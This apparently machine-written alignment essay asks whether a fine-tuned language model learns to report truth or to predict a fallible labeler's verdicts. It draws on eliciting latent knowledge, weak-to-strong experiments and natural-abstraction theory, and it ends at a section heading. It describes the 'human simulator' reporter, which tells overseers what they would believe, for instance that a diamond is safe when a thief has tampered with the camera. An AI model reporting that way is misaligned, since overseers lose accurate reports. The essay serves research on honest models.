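# Truth and the supervisor's judgment as competing concepts in pretrained language models

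## The two concepts and how salience is measured

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, most of it written by people, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller set of examples labeled with the output they want. The people who supply the labels (supervisors, or labelers) make mistakes. A model trained on those labels can learn to report what is true, or it can learn to predict what the labeler would say, including the mistakes. Both approaches give the same answer on most training examples. The difference matters most on questions the labeler cannot judge, because a prediction of the labeler's verdict is no more reliable there than the verdict itself.

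Suppose a company fine-tunes a base model to mark statements true or false, using one labeler's verdicts. The labeler is careful but believes some common misconceptions, for instance that lightning never strikes the same place twice. The labeler also has a few false beliefs that hardly anyone else shares.

### What the model could learn from the labels

At least four concepts fit nearly all of this labeler's verdicts. The invented statements below show where they differ. The last column is for a character who might appear in a prompt, a sailor in a story who thinks the Earth is flat and whose mast has been hit by lightning twice.

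| Statement | What is true | What people in general would say | What this labeler would say | What the sailor would say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | True | True | True |
| Lightning never strikes the same place twice | False | True | True | False |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | False | True | False | True |
| The Danube flows into the Mediterranean | False | False | True | False |
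| The Earth is round | True | True | True | False |

"What is true" here means true as far as the model can tell. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes honesty, which means reporting what one believes, from truthfulness, which requires the report to be correct. A model can be honest but wrong when it has a gap in its knowledge.

Only statements on which the columns differ can show which concept a model has learned. Most of the labeler's errors are also popular ones, so a fine-tuned model that repeats the lightning error may be following this labeler or people in general. Telling these apart requires a statement like the one about the Danube, where the labeler and most people differ. The sailor matters because a base model continues text as its apparent author would, so the wording of a prompt can change the model's answers without changing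 what it has learned about lightning.

Researchers look for these concepts as features, which are properties of the input that they can read from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). A truth-tracking feature follows the first column and a supervisor-predicting feature follows the third. Logic alone does not separate these features because all four columns are truth-like. Someone who affirms a statement will usually deny its negation, whether or not the statement is true.

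Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gave the two main outcomes their usual names. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A second component, the reporter, learns from human answers to say whether the diamond is still there. One possible reporter, the direct translator, translates what the system has worked out about the vault into human terms. Another, the human simulator, computes what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video. The two reporters agree wherever people can tell what happened. They disagree when a thief has tampered with the camera. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares a safe vault and a robbed one that produce identical footage. The simulator says the diamond is there in both cases, while the translator says so only for the safe vault. Any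 mistake in the human answers favors the simulator, which copies it. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, since even with perfect answers both reporters fit the training data equally well.

### Present, readable, preferred, used

A concept can be "in" a model in several senses. It is present if some procedure, however elaborate, can recover it from the activations. It is easy to read out if a simple procedure can recover it from a few examples. It is the model's default if the model applies it when the examples fit a rival concept equally well. The model's outputs depend on it if changing only the concept's value changes them.

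A model can represent a concept without using it. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a known failure of BERT, an early language model. After fine-tuning to classify whether one sentence implies another, BERT labeled "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet classifiers can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, so the concept was present and fairly readable, but the fine-tuned model did not use it.

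Lovering and colleagues then tested what determines which of two competing features a model learns. They trained small networks on number sequences in which a target feature always fixed the label and a spurious feature, the presence of the number 2, usually accompanied it. When the target was just as easy to detect (the presence of the number 1), the networks learned it once 0.1% of training examples were counterexamples, which showed the spurious feature alone. When the target was much harder to detect (the first number equals the last), they kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples. Pretrained language models followed the same pattern on grammar tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) found a similar trade-off in GPT-2 trained by reward. Across three tasks with progressively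 harder targets, the share of counterexamples needed rose from 1% to 5% to 50%.

In these experiments, the target feature is the one that always predicts the label. When the labeler is fallible, that feature is the labeler's opinion. Truth is then the spurious feature, because it predicts the label only some of the time, for example nine times in ten. Anyone who wants an honest model therefore hopes that it learns the spurious feature instead of the target.

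### Four working measures

Salience is how readily a model uses a concept when the examples leave open which concept the trainer wants. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, use salience to explain some of their results but list "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" as an open question. Studies measure it with four proxies.

One measure of salience is linear readability. A researcher trains a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, on a model's frozen activations and uses its accuracy as the score. Across a set of language tasks, Burns and colleagues' probes reached 72% with correct labels, against 82% for fine-tuning the whole model. When they first fine-tuned the model on a weak supervisor's faulty labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, it reached 78%, so readability can change after pretraining. Accuracy also doesn't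 show how hard a concept is to learn. A probe may detect equally well that a sentence contains "dog" and that "dog" is the subject of "run", but need far more examples for the second. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This count is higher when the probe learns slowly as well as when it makes errors.

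Another measure of salience is which feature a search without labels finds first. Such a search can only look for a pattern that truth should have. For example, contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a feature that gives opposite, confident scores to the two answers to a question. Opinions have that pattern too, so the first feature CCS finds may belong to any column of the table.

Prompting gives a third measure. The researcher puts a few solved examples in the prompt and counts how many the model needs, or picks examples that fit two concepts and checks which one the model applies to new cases. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used ambiguous examples this way and found that GPT-3 leaned toward sentiment over topic. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that five correct examples did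 little for most model sizes but worked about as well as fine-tuning for the largest. They suspect that prompting works especially well on tasks that resemble the pretraining text, in which case it would overstate the salience of familiar concepts.

The last measure is ease of fine-tuning, counted in labels, training steps or adjustable parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits of information from a single example can unlock much of its performance, and that teaching a new ability takes orders of magnitude more information.

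The four measures need not agree, and there is some evidence that they don't. The 2026 post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, on a project that used an automated research tool from Redwood Research, compares features in pairs. For example, a classifier is trained to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested on Spanish prose and English code to see which feature it relies on. Across 1,326 such comparisons among 37 features in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, a single strength score per feature (much like a chess rating) predicted which feature would prevail 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned classifiers and 96.5% for probes. But a feature's strength under fine-tuning correlated only weakly with its strength under probing. Naming the desired feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model toward it but had little effect on the probe.

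Whether a passage asserts something false was among the weakest features, and largely stayed so in a model with 27 billion parameters. That is discouraging, but the other features were things like language and formatting, not another person's opinion of the same claim. The result therefore doesn't show whether truth or the labeler's judgment is more salient. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one of the post's conclusions is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right.

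### Salience in bits

EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the weak-to-strong experiments on open models, interprets salience in Bayesian terms. On this view, the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. This raises the question of how many labels it would take to overturn that prior.

Salience can be measured using description length. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard two-part form, in which the total description length for a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis plus the number needed to describe the data given the hypothesis. A label to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to describe, which is also the model's training loss on that label.

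What follows is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a result from any source. Let D be the extra bits needed to point to "what this labeler would say" rather than to "what is true", given everything in the pretrained model. Set D at 100 and let the labeler err on 10% of items. A model that reports the truth can do no better than give the true answer a probability of 90%. It then incurs 0.152 bits when the labeler is right and 3.322 bits when the labeler is wrong:

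0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.469 bits per label

A perfect model of the labeler needs the 100 bits at the start and no additional bits for each label. The two descriptions are equally long at 100 / 0.469, or about 213 labels, roughly 21 of them errors. Beyond that point, the labeler concept gives the shorter description.

If the best available model of the labeler still leaves r bits of uncertainty per label, the totals meet at D / (0.469 − r) instead. The outcome is very sensitive to these quantities:

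| Case | Bits saved per label by modeling the labeler | Labels until the totals meet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% errors, all predictable, D = 100 | 0.469 | 213 |
| The same, D = 10 | 0.469 | 21 |
| 1% errors, all predictable, D = 100 | 0.081 | about 1,240 |
| 10% errors, from coin-flip guesses on a fifth of the items, D = 100 | 0.269 | 372 |
| 10% errors, purely random, D = 100 | 0 | never |

Random labeling errors don't reduce truth's initial advantage, however many labels there are. Nobody can predict these errors, so both concepts incur the same 0.469 bits per label. Donoway and colleagues make the related point that a model may memorize wholly random labels but learns nothing from them that helps on new cases. The coin-flip row is the intermediate case, because someone who knows the labeler can predict which topics the labeler guesses on but not the guesses themselves.

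The example assumes that the model knows the truth of every item and that the truth-reporting model has the right confidence. A truth-reporting model that assigned 99% probability to true answers would need 0.677 bits per label and lose its lead after about 148 labels. The example also assumes that training selects the shortest total description, which gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, does not necessarily do.

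It also leaves out a compromise, which is the truth with a list of exceptions. If all the errors come from five misconceptions and each takes 15 bits to specify, the list adds 75 bits and the compromise predicts the labels perfectly. It overtakes plain truth after 160 labels and stays ahead of the full model of the labeler. A model that learned it would repeat the five misconceptions and be honest about everything else, which is a much better result than its fit to the labels suggests.

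The least certain assumption is that D is positive. Christiano and colleagues describe a case where D would be negative because the system's internal picture of the world is so vast and alien that translating it into human terms takes a longer description than simulating a human. They also note that a system that predicts human behavior already contains a model of people, which a reporter could reuse. Even a positive D may be small if pretraining has left both concepts ready for use. Donoway and colleagues point out that when only a few rules are possible, a single example can determine which applies. For instance, one solved problem can show that the answer to "What is 2 + 2?" should be "4" and not "a simple addition problem".

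Christiano and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by using fewer labels. They argue that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. In the units above, an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 gives the truth concept a penalty of about 15 bits over the whole training set, which even a modest head start would offset. They add that the honest reporter may need a lot of data in the hardest cases, which would lower the tolerable error rate.

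### Performance gap recovered

Experiments on fallible supervision usually report a single score, the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced. It compares the weak supervisor, a strong student trained on the supervisor's labels, and a ceiling, the same strong model trained on correct labels:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the labeler is right on 90% of statements, the ceiling is 98%, and the student reaches 94%, PGR is (94 − 90)/(98 − 90), or 0.5. A student that matched the ceiling would score 1, while one that copied the labeler perfectly would score 0, as EleutherAI notes, despite fitting the labels as well as possible.

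PGR counts correct answers without distinguishing those that match the labeler's from those that correct its errors. On a hundred statements, the student with 94% accuracy may have corrected four of the labeler's ten errors, or corrected eight and added four of its own. Telling these cases apart requires checking the student's answers on the items the labeler got wrong.

The choice of supervisor also matters. Burns and colleagues used small language models in place of people, and little in pretraining would teach a large model to predict a small one's mistakes, so D is probably large. D may be smaller for human errors, because base models learn from an enormous amount of text by people who make them. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will likely have salient representations of human behavior, and that copying the supervisor may therefore be easier to avoid in their experiments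 than when the supervisor is human.

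## Theoretical arguments from natural abstractions

The labeler's opinion starts at a disadvantage only if pretraining has made truth easier to pick out. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a reason to expect something like this, arguing that some concepts follow the structure of the world so closely that almost any good predictor will learn them. If truth is such a concept and one person's opinion is not, a few labels should be enough to point a model to the truth.

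### What makes a summary natural

Wentworth's post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) claims that most systems affect distant things through a summary containing far less information than a full description of the system. It also claims that many kinds of mind, human and artificial, will use roughly these summaries as their concepts.

Trees are the usual example of a natural abstraction. Wentworth (2020) explains in *Alignment By Default* that noise in the air wipes out information about the exact position of each molecule in a tree before it can reach an observer across a field. The information that survives is roughly what people mean by "tree". Accurate prediction alone would not produce the concept, because a simulation of every molecule in a forest could predict everything a forester could without identifying which molecules make up a tree. Neural networks have far too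 little capacity for such a simulation, and in some of them a single neuron or direction responds to trees.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a precise form. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

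Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

Mediation means that, given Λ, one part of the observations provides no further information about the other. H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, so redundancy means that either part alone is enough to determine Λ. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading anywhere in the container, and given that reading, the molecules in one corner provide no further information about those in another.

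The conditions are easy to calculate in an example with coins. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one landing heads 70% of the time and the other 30%. Someone draws a coin and flips it repeatedly, and two observers each record half of the flips. The kind of coin satisfies mediation exactly, because anyone who knows the kind learns nothing about one flip from another. Redundancy depends on how many flips each observer sees. A single flip leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the kind, ten flips leave 0.32, and a hundred leave less than 0.0001. With a hundred flips each, the kind of coin is for practical purposes a natural latent. The exact sequence that one observer saw is not a natural latent, because the other observer cannot reconstruct it.

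The main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. Whatever the two parts have in common must pass through the mediator, and that includes any redundant quantity. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The two results nearly always match, so the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The coin's bias must therefore determine that result to within about 0.12 bits.

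This is why different learners might end up with equivalent concepts. Suppose Alice uses a natural latent, and Bob uses any latent that satisfies mediation and makes the same predictions about the two parts. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's. This is guaranteed only for natural latents, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. To be a function of Bob's latent in both cases, Alice's must satisfy redundancy.

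But the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and that translation could still be very complicated. The theorem also covers ideal Bayesian reasoners. For real systems, Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuition that limited bandwidth and the need for robustness will often favor natural latents. Some sets of observations have no natural latent.

### "Alignment by Default" and its window

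*Alignment By Default* applies the hypothesis to human values, not to truth. A network first learns to predict unlabeled data and, with luck, acquires a simple internal representation of human values. Developers then train it on data about what people want. These data are only a proxy for values, but they may be noisy enough to be consistent with both the values themselves and the process that produced the data. A network that already represents values can then score well by using that representation.

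The system could score even better by modeling how the data were produced, and Wentworth can only hope that the noise keeps it from learning to do so. The data therefore have to fall within a window, good enough to show that values are the relevant concept but bad enough to hide the details of the collection process. "This window may not even exist," Wentworth writes. In a comment under the post, Wentworth defines that process broadly. When the data are people's choices, for instance, it includes their mistaken reasoning and their habits.

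Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values, a 10–20% chance that the rest of the path works if they do, and about a 10% chance that the whole path works in the short term. In later comments, Wentworth is more cautious about the first claim, fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that values are.

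The same reasoning applies to truth, with the labeler in place of the collection process. In the earlier bits-per-label example, a head start of 100 bits lasted for about 213 labels, which is the upper edge of the window. For the lower edge, suppose that truth is one of 1,000 equally salient concepts and that the others predict the labels no better than chance. Picking out one concept in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and a label that is right nine times in ten supplies about 0.53 bits, so the trainer needs around 19 labels. The window then runs from about 19 to 213 labels. With a head start of only 10 bits, the upper edge falls to about 21 labels, leaving almost no window.

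The kind of error also matters, since only predictable mistakes reveal the labeling process. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about training on human feedback, starts from a claim by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". One speaker expects an AI to form a human-like concept of happiness without labels. However, this speaker expects training on ratings to make the AI pursue its concept of what the rating process rewards instead, because doing so earns more reward wherever the two concepts differ. The other speaker answers that the AI has no detailed model of its raters early in training, so it may learn to pursue simpler concepts first.

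That answer is weaker for language models because they learn a great deal about people, though not about these particular raters, before they are trained on any labels.

### From facts about the world to the truth of a sentence

Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss the truth of sentences, and extending an argument about facts in the world to cover it is harder than it looks. The course of the Danube is plausibly a natural latent. It can be inferred from atlases, shipping timetables, and histories of the cities along its banks, so a model that predicts all of these well should represent it somehow.

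A truth-tracking feature has to respond in the same way to a correct sentence about the Danube and a correct sentence about lightning, although rivers and storms share no hidden quantity that both sentences reflect. A model could represent where every river flows without computing a variable shared by all true sentences. Individual facts can therefore be natural abstractions without truth in general being one. A general truth feature would have to arise for another reason, such as its usefulness in predicting text by authors who mostly tell the truth.

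Other sentences fail earlier, at the redundancy requirement. For example, the number of coins the labeler had in one pocket last Tuesday probably left no trace in any two independent sources. The answers to some questions that people cannot check may also lack redundant traces, and those questions are where an honest model would be most useful. However, a model may find traces that people overlook.

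### Popular belief passes the same test

The most damaging objection appears in the comments on *Alignment By Default*. Chris Leong points out that a very good predictor would have a concept of human values and also concepts of what people say about values, probably a separate one for each of several groups. If the training data come from what people say, one of those concepts will fit the data better than the concept of human values, and this becomes more likely the more of them there are. Wentworth basically agrees, calling this "exactly why I expect alignment-by-default to most likely fail" even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is correct.

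The objection applies at least as strongly to truth. Popular belief about lightning is stable, and thousands of documents record it. A calculation with invented numbers shows how popular belief compares with truth on the two formal conditions. Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false, and popular belief is right about nine such statements in ten. Suppose also that we divide everything written on the subject into two large piles. In one scenario, the writers know only the popular belief and repeat it with occasional random errors. In the other, both piles also contain independent evidence, such as engineers' records of masts that lightning has hit more than once.

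In the table, the mediation error is the information the two piles still share once a reader knows the latent. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after reading one pile. Both errors are measured in bits, and both are zero for a natural latent.

| Latent | Belief only: mediation error | Belief only: redundancy error | With independent evidence: mediation error | With independent evidence: redundancy error |
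|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Popular belief | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Truth and popular belief together | 0 | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |

When writers only repeat one another, the natural latent is popular belief, not truth. If writers also draw on independent evidence, truth satisfies redundancy, meaning that it can be inferred from either of the two piles of text alone. By the theorem, any latents that fully explain what the two piles have in common must then determine both truth and popular belief, and the natural latent is the pair.

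The conditions give no reason to prefer truth over what people believe, or even to store the two separately. A model could keep the same information as one feature for "people believe this" and another for "people are wrong about this". Truth would then be present only as a combination of the two (people believe the statement and are right, or disbelieve it and are wrong), which a linear probe reading those features could not recover. So the theorem supports the presence of truth in a good model of the world, but gives little evidence about how salient it is.

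Wentworth also informally checks whether people can usually grasp a concept from a few examples without a definition. Popular belief passes this check too. Suppose a list marks "lightning never strikes twice" and "the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" as yes, but "the Danube flows into the Mediterranean" as no. Most people would soon guess that the list records common beliefs.

### One particular labeler

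The labeler imagined earlier says yes to the lightning myth, no to the Great Wall and yes to the Danube flowing into the Mediterranean. These answers follow no obvious rule. The labeler's opinions also fail the redundancy condition, because the pretraining text contains almost no record of them, though it would contain far more of a prolific newspaper columnist's. So far, these points favor truth over the labeler's judgment.

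If we split 10,000 fine-tuning labels from the same person into two halves, each half will show much the same habits, perhaps a trust in folklore or a weakness in geography. Given the facts and those habits, the halves have little else in common. The habits therefore come close to meeting both conditions over the fine-tuning data, even though they failed over the pretraining data. A false belief that affects only one label still fails, because the half without that label contains no sign of it.

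Since a base model already has concepts of many kinds of people, "a careful reader who never studied geography" may be a short description that covers most of the labeler's errors. On this argument, errors that the labeler shares with many other people are the most likely to lead a model away from the truth, because pretraining has already supplied a concept for them, and errors peculiar to the labeler are the least likely to.

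### Do models converge, and on what?

Similar representations in separately trained networks would support the claim about learners, and Wentworth and Lorell cite such evidence. In the best-known version of this idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) suggested that as networks grow and improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarizes the reasoning: images and text are both projections of the same underlying world, so a model of images and a model of text should come to resemble each other.

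One test compares a vision model with a language model using captioned pictures. A researcher finds each picture's nearest neighbors in the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbors in the language model, then counts how many they have in common. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models shared more neighbors with the vision model.

Part of that rise may come from how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some scores increase with network width even when the representations are unrelated. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers and deeper networks have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeating the whole analysis many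 times, and counting only similarity beyond what shuffled data would normally produce.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairings of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares overall geometry. It stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by overlap among the ten nearest neighbors. They conclude that models' representations increasingly match in which items are neighbors, but not in how far apart the items are, and they call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

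That conclusion is already disputed. In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the choice of the best pair of layers can itself remove the trend in overall geometry. They consider global convergence an open question and note that the original evidence came from neighbor overlap, a much weaker kind of agreement than the hypothesis describes.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more skeptical. Among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, it reports a CKA similarity score of 0.864 for randomly initialized networks and 0.612 for trained ones. Similarity was also strongest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data, not to a common model of reality. The comparison shows that architecture alone can produce a high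 score, but the remaining similarity could still reflect the world, since training could replace similarity due to architecture with a smaller amount due to what the models learned about the world.

The choice between truth and opinion depends on what the models converge on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a modest reading, in which models may come to share a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. For a language model, that structure includes the people who wrote the text. Similarly, *an ontology of representations limits of universality* describes the target as a human-scale world that has already passed through human instruments and theories.

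The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares concept learning with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to swim fast and efficiently, and both shapes depend on having a spine, which squid lack. Learners may likewise share a concept because they face similar pressures and learn from similar data, such as data made by people. Their agreement may also be shallow. An image classifier can recognize apples as reliably as a person does, yet a barely visible change to the picture may make it classify the apple as a toaster. One commenter replies that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use few resources, are nearly universal. That is a reasonable defense of the general hypothesis, but it doesn't help here, because a model under exactly those pressures would still learn popular misconceptions from text that repeats them.

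Two models will agree with each other on every statement whether both track popular belief or both track the truth, so a similarity score cannot distinguish these cases. Adding more models trained on the same text provides little independent evidence. Neighbor overlap is especially poorly suited to distinguishing truth from popular belief, since "lightning never strikes the same place twice" and its negation are likely to be close neighbors in almost any model, whatever it represents about their truth.

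Comparisons between images and text are somewhat better, because photographs don't repeat the lightning myth. But the captions in such tests mostly describe what is in the picture, and on that subject truth and popular belief coincide. *The Concept of Representation in ML* connects convergence to an old philosophical difficulty, the disjunction problem. Suppose a feature is active for every true statement and also for popular falsehoods. It could represent truth and be mistaken about the misconceptions, or represent popular belief and make no mistakes. Convergence between models would look the same either way. A more informative test would compare a language model with a system trained only on raw measurements, using questions that most people get wrong.

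## Theoretical arguments from predicting text that people wrote

Collin Burns argued in December 2022 that a general truth feature should form in a language model because it helps the model predict text. The main objection is that people wrote the text, so a model has to learn what people believe to predict it well, and knowing the truth may help only where some writer already knew it.

### Why truth would help a predictor

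Burns's argument begins with sentiment. A review that starts angrily usually continues angrily, so tracking the reviewer's mood helps a model predict the rest. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single neuron came to separate positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy. When they fixed that neuron at an extreme value, the network wrote reviews with the corresponding sentiment.

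Burns expects truth to work the same way. True text tends to precede more true text because careful authors are careful throughout a document. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all documents come from careful authors, whose statements are true 95% of the time, and half from careless ones, whose statements are true 60% of the time. Before reading anything, a model should give the next statement a 77.5% chance of being true. After five true statements, the author is 91% likely to be careful, and the next statement is about 92% likely to be true. The model can make that adjustment only if it can tell that the first five statements were true.

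This step is sound, but it also supports any other concept that sorts authors as well as truth does. If we replace "true" with "widely believed" in the example, the arithmetic is the same. Truth is a better predictor only in passages where the two differ and the text follows the truth.

Burns gives two more reasons for optimism: networks often represent a feature as a simple direction in their activations, and truth obeys logical rules. Both suggest that a truth feature could be found if it exists, but neither distinguishes truth from popular belief. Burns guesses that the truth-like features in 2022 models roughly corresponded to "what a human would say is true" and nothing more.

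### Questions no person can answer

The argument for truth itself therefore concerns models that can answer questions people can't. Burns imagines a prompt full of such questions, each followed by the correct answer, and predicts that a good enough model would go on to answer new questions of the same kind correctly. To do so, it would have to detect that the earlier answers were correct, which means representing their truth.

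No author could have written this prompt, so nothing in the pretraining text looks like it, but a predictor only has to assign such an author some probability. Suppose a model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to an expert who always answers these questions correctly, and the rest to an author who guesses at random. Each correct yes-or-no answer doubles the odds of the expert, so the two are about equally likely after 20 correct answers, and the expert is about a thousand times more likely after 30. If the model assigned the expert zero probability, no number of correct answers would raise it, and Burns acknowledges that developers may have to adjust the prompt or the training to prevent this.

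One commenter accepted the prediction about new answers but questioned what follows from it. A model can use its knowledge to produce a correct answer without having a simple feature that marks sentences as true. The commenter's question was whether "report the truth" is simpler to read out of the model than "use your knowledge to give the answer that minimizes the loss". When a fallible person supplies the labels, the answer that minimizes the loss is that person's answer, so this is the same comparison as the one between the direct translator and the human simulator. Burns argues that truth will be present but gives little reason to think it will be the simpler of the two.

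The commenter still thought the hypothesis was more likely than not to hold, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns put the probability at 75–80%, but most of that came from the qualification that developers could easily make the model represent truth even if it did not do so by default.

Burns also worries that a model might have superhuman knowledge and never connect it to sentences. The game-playing program MuZero has a superhuman grasp of its games, but none of it is connected to words. A language model could likewise learn something from numerical data or computer code and not use it to evaluate an English sentence on the subject. The commenter was most concerned about this problem, especially for systems that do not learn mainly from human statements. The argument from the imagined prompt doesn't resolve it, because it assumes that the model can apply its knowledge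 to questions in words. Pretraining constantly rewards that connection for facts people write about, but the argument doesn't establish whether the connection generalizes to facts nobody has written about.

Another commenter proposed a stronger rival to truth than popular belief: the worldview of the most accurate authors. A model with this concept would reject the lightning myth, because accurate authors do. It would also give sensible answers to new questions by working out what such authors would conclude. It would fail only on errors that the most accurate authors share. Burns replied that models probably learn this concept by default in many settings, but that truth should improve prediction in at least some, such as the imagined prompt.

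For anyone training on human labels, the worldview of the best authors would be much better than an ordinary labeler's judgment, and tests that use expert answers as the standard could not distinguish it from truth.

### What the text records

Andreas argues that a text predictor models writers, using the example of an encyclopedia with three kinds of authors. Some believe a set of propositions A, some believe a different set B, and some believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has one author, whom the text doesn't identify. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, each containing ten propositions. By the fifth token of an article, a linear probe on the network's activations could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy.

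That is about as well as anyone could do. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an ideal reader who has seen five propositions would be right 97.9% of the time, failing only when an author who believes everything draws all five from one set. But the encyclopedia contains no information about which propositions are true, since the articles would be the same whether A were true and B false or the reverse. Andreas concludes that we have no reason to expect a model trained on such a corpus to hold, as a whole, a belief about any proposition, and that the beliefs "exist only for individual agents being modeled in context".

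Real text is different because the facts affect what it says. Andreas gives an example from GPT-3. In the prompt, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber, which Pat has never seen done before. The model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and then that Pat is wrong, because without air both fall at the same rate. Writing this continuation required information about both Pat's belief and the physics.

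Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, likewise argue that accurate prediction requires factual knowledge and models of the people in a text, including its implied author. Their example is a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that David wants it too. To continue the story, a language model has to track both the facts and what Linda believes about them.

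Some researchers' descriptions of base models seem to leave no place for truth. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising actor who keeps many possible characters open. Suppose the chatbot agrees to think of an object in a game of twenty questions. If the player gives up and asks for the answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies, because it never chose one. In the same way, they argue, a base model never settles on one character and has no "true authentic voice" beneath the characters.

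A model without a voice of its own can still represent facts about the world. The sailor in the earlier table says that the Earth is flat, but a model writing about the voyage has to treat the Earth as round for the sailor to get home by sailing west. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters, and their account doesn't rule out a representation of the facts that is shared across characters. Their account does imply that a base model asked for its opinion will give some character's opinion.

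Two commenters argued over this point in a later online discussion. One held that a base model contains only simulations of people, so the closest thing to knowledge in it is a kind of average of human opinion, which the model then adjusts for the particular author. The other replied with a story in which children go to the kitchen to eat some cookies, not knowing that their father has already eaten them all. The children all believe the cookies are there, but in the next line they find none, so a predictor that averages the characters' beliefs would get that line wrong.

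The second commenter added that a model can store information more efficiently by keeping one version of reality and representing beliefs and fictions as small departures from it. Even in a fantasy novel, water is wet and fire burns. The first commenter conceded that "average" was the wrong word, but doubted that a model would store facts in a recognizably different way from Catholic doctrine or vampire lore, which also apply in some contexts and not in others.

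The cookie story shows that a model benefits from tracking facts that surprise the characters. The author knew those facts and wrote the next line accordingly. But tracking facts that would surprise every author improves prediction only if those facts left traces in the text that no author understood.

The argument from economy is also weak because the most compact way to store people's opinions need not involve the truth. Imagine 1,000 statements, each as likely to be true as false, and ten groups of writers. Storing each group's opinions separately takes 10,000 bits. If each group is wrong about 50 statements, storing the truth once, plus a list of exceptions for each group, takes about 3,800 bits. But if the groups share many of their errors, each may differ from the most common opinions on only 30 statements. Storing those common opinions once, plus each group's exceptions, then takes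 about 2,900 bits. With these invented numbers, a model that only had to predict opinions would do best to organize its knowledge around popular belief. It would add the truth, as one more list of exceptions, only if that helped it predict something else, such as what people find when they check.

### How many truth-like features?

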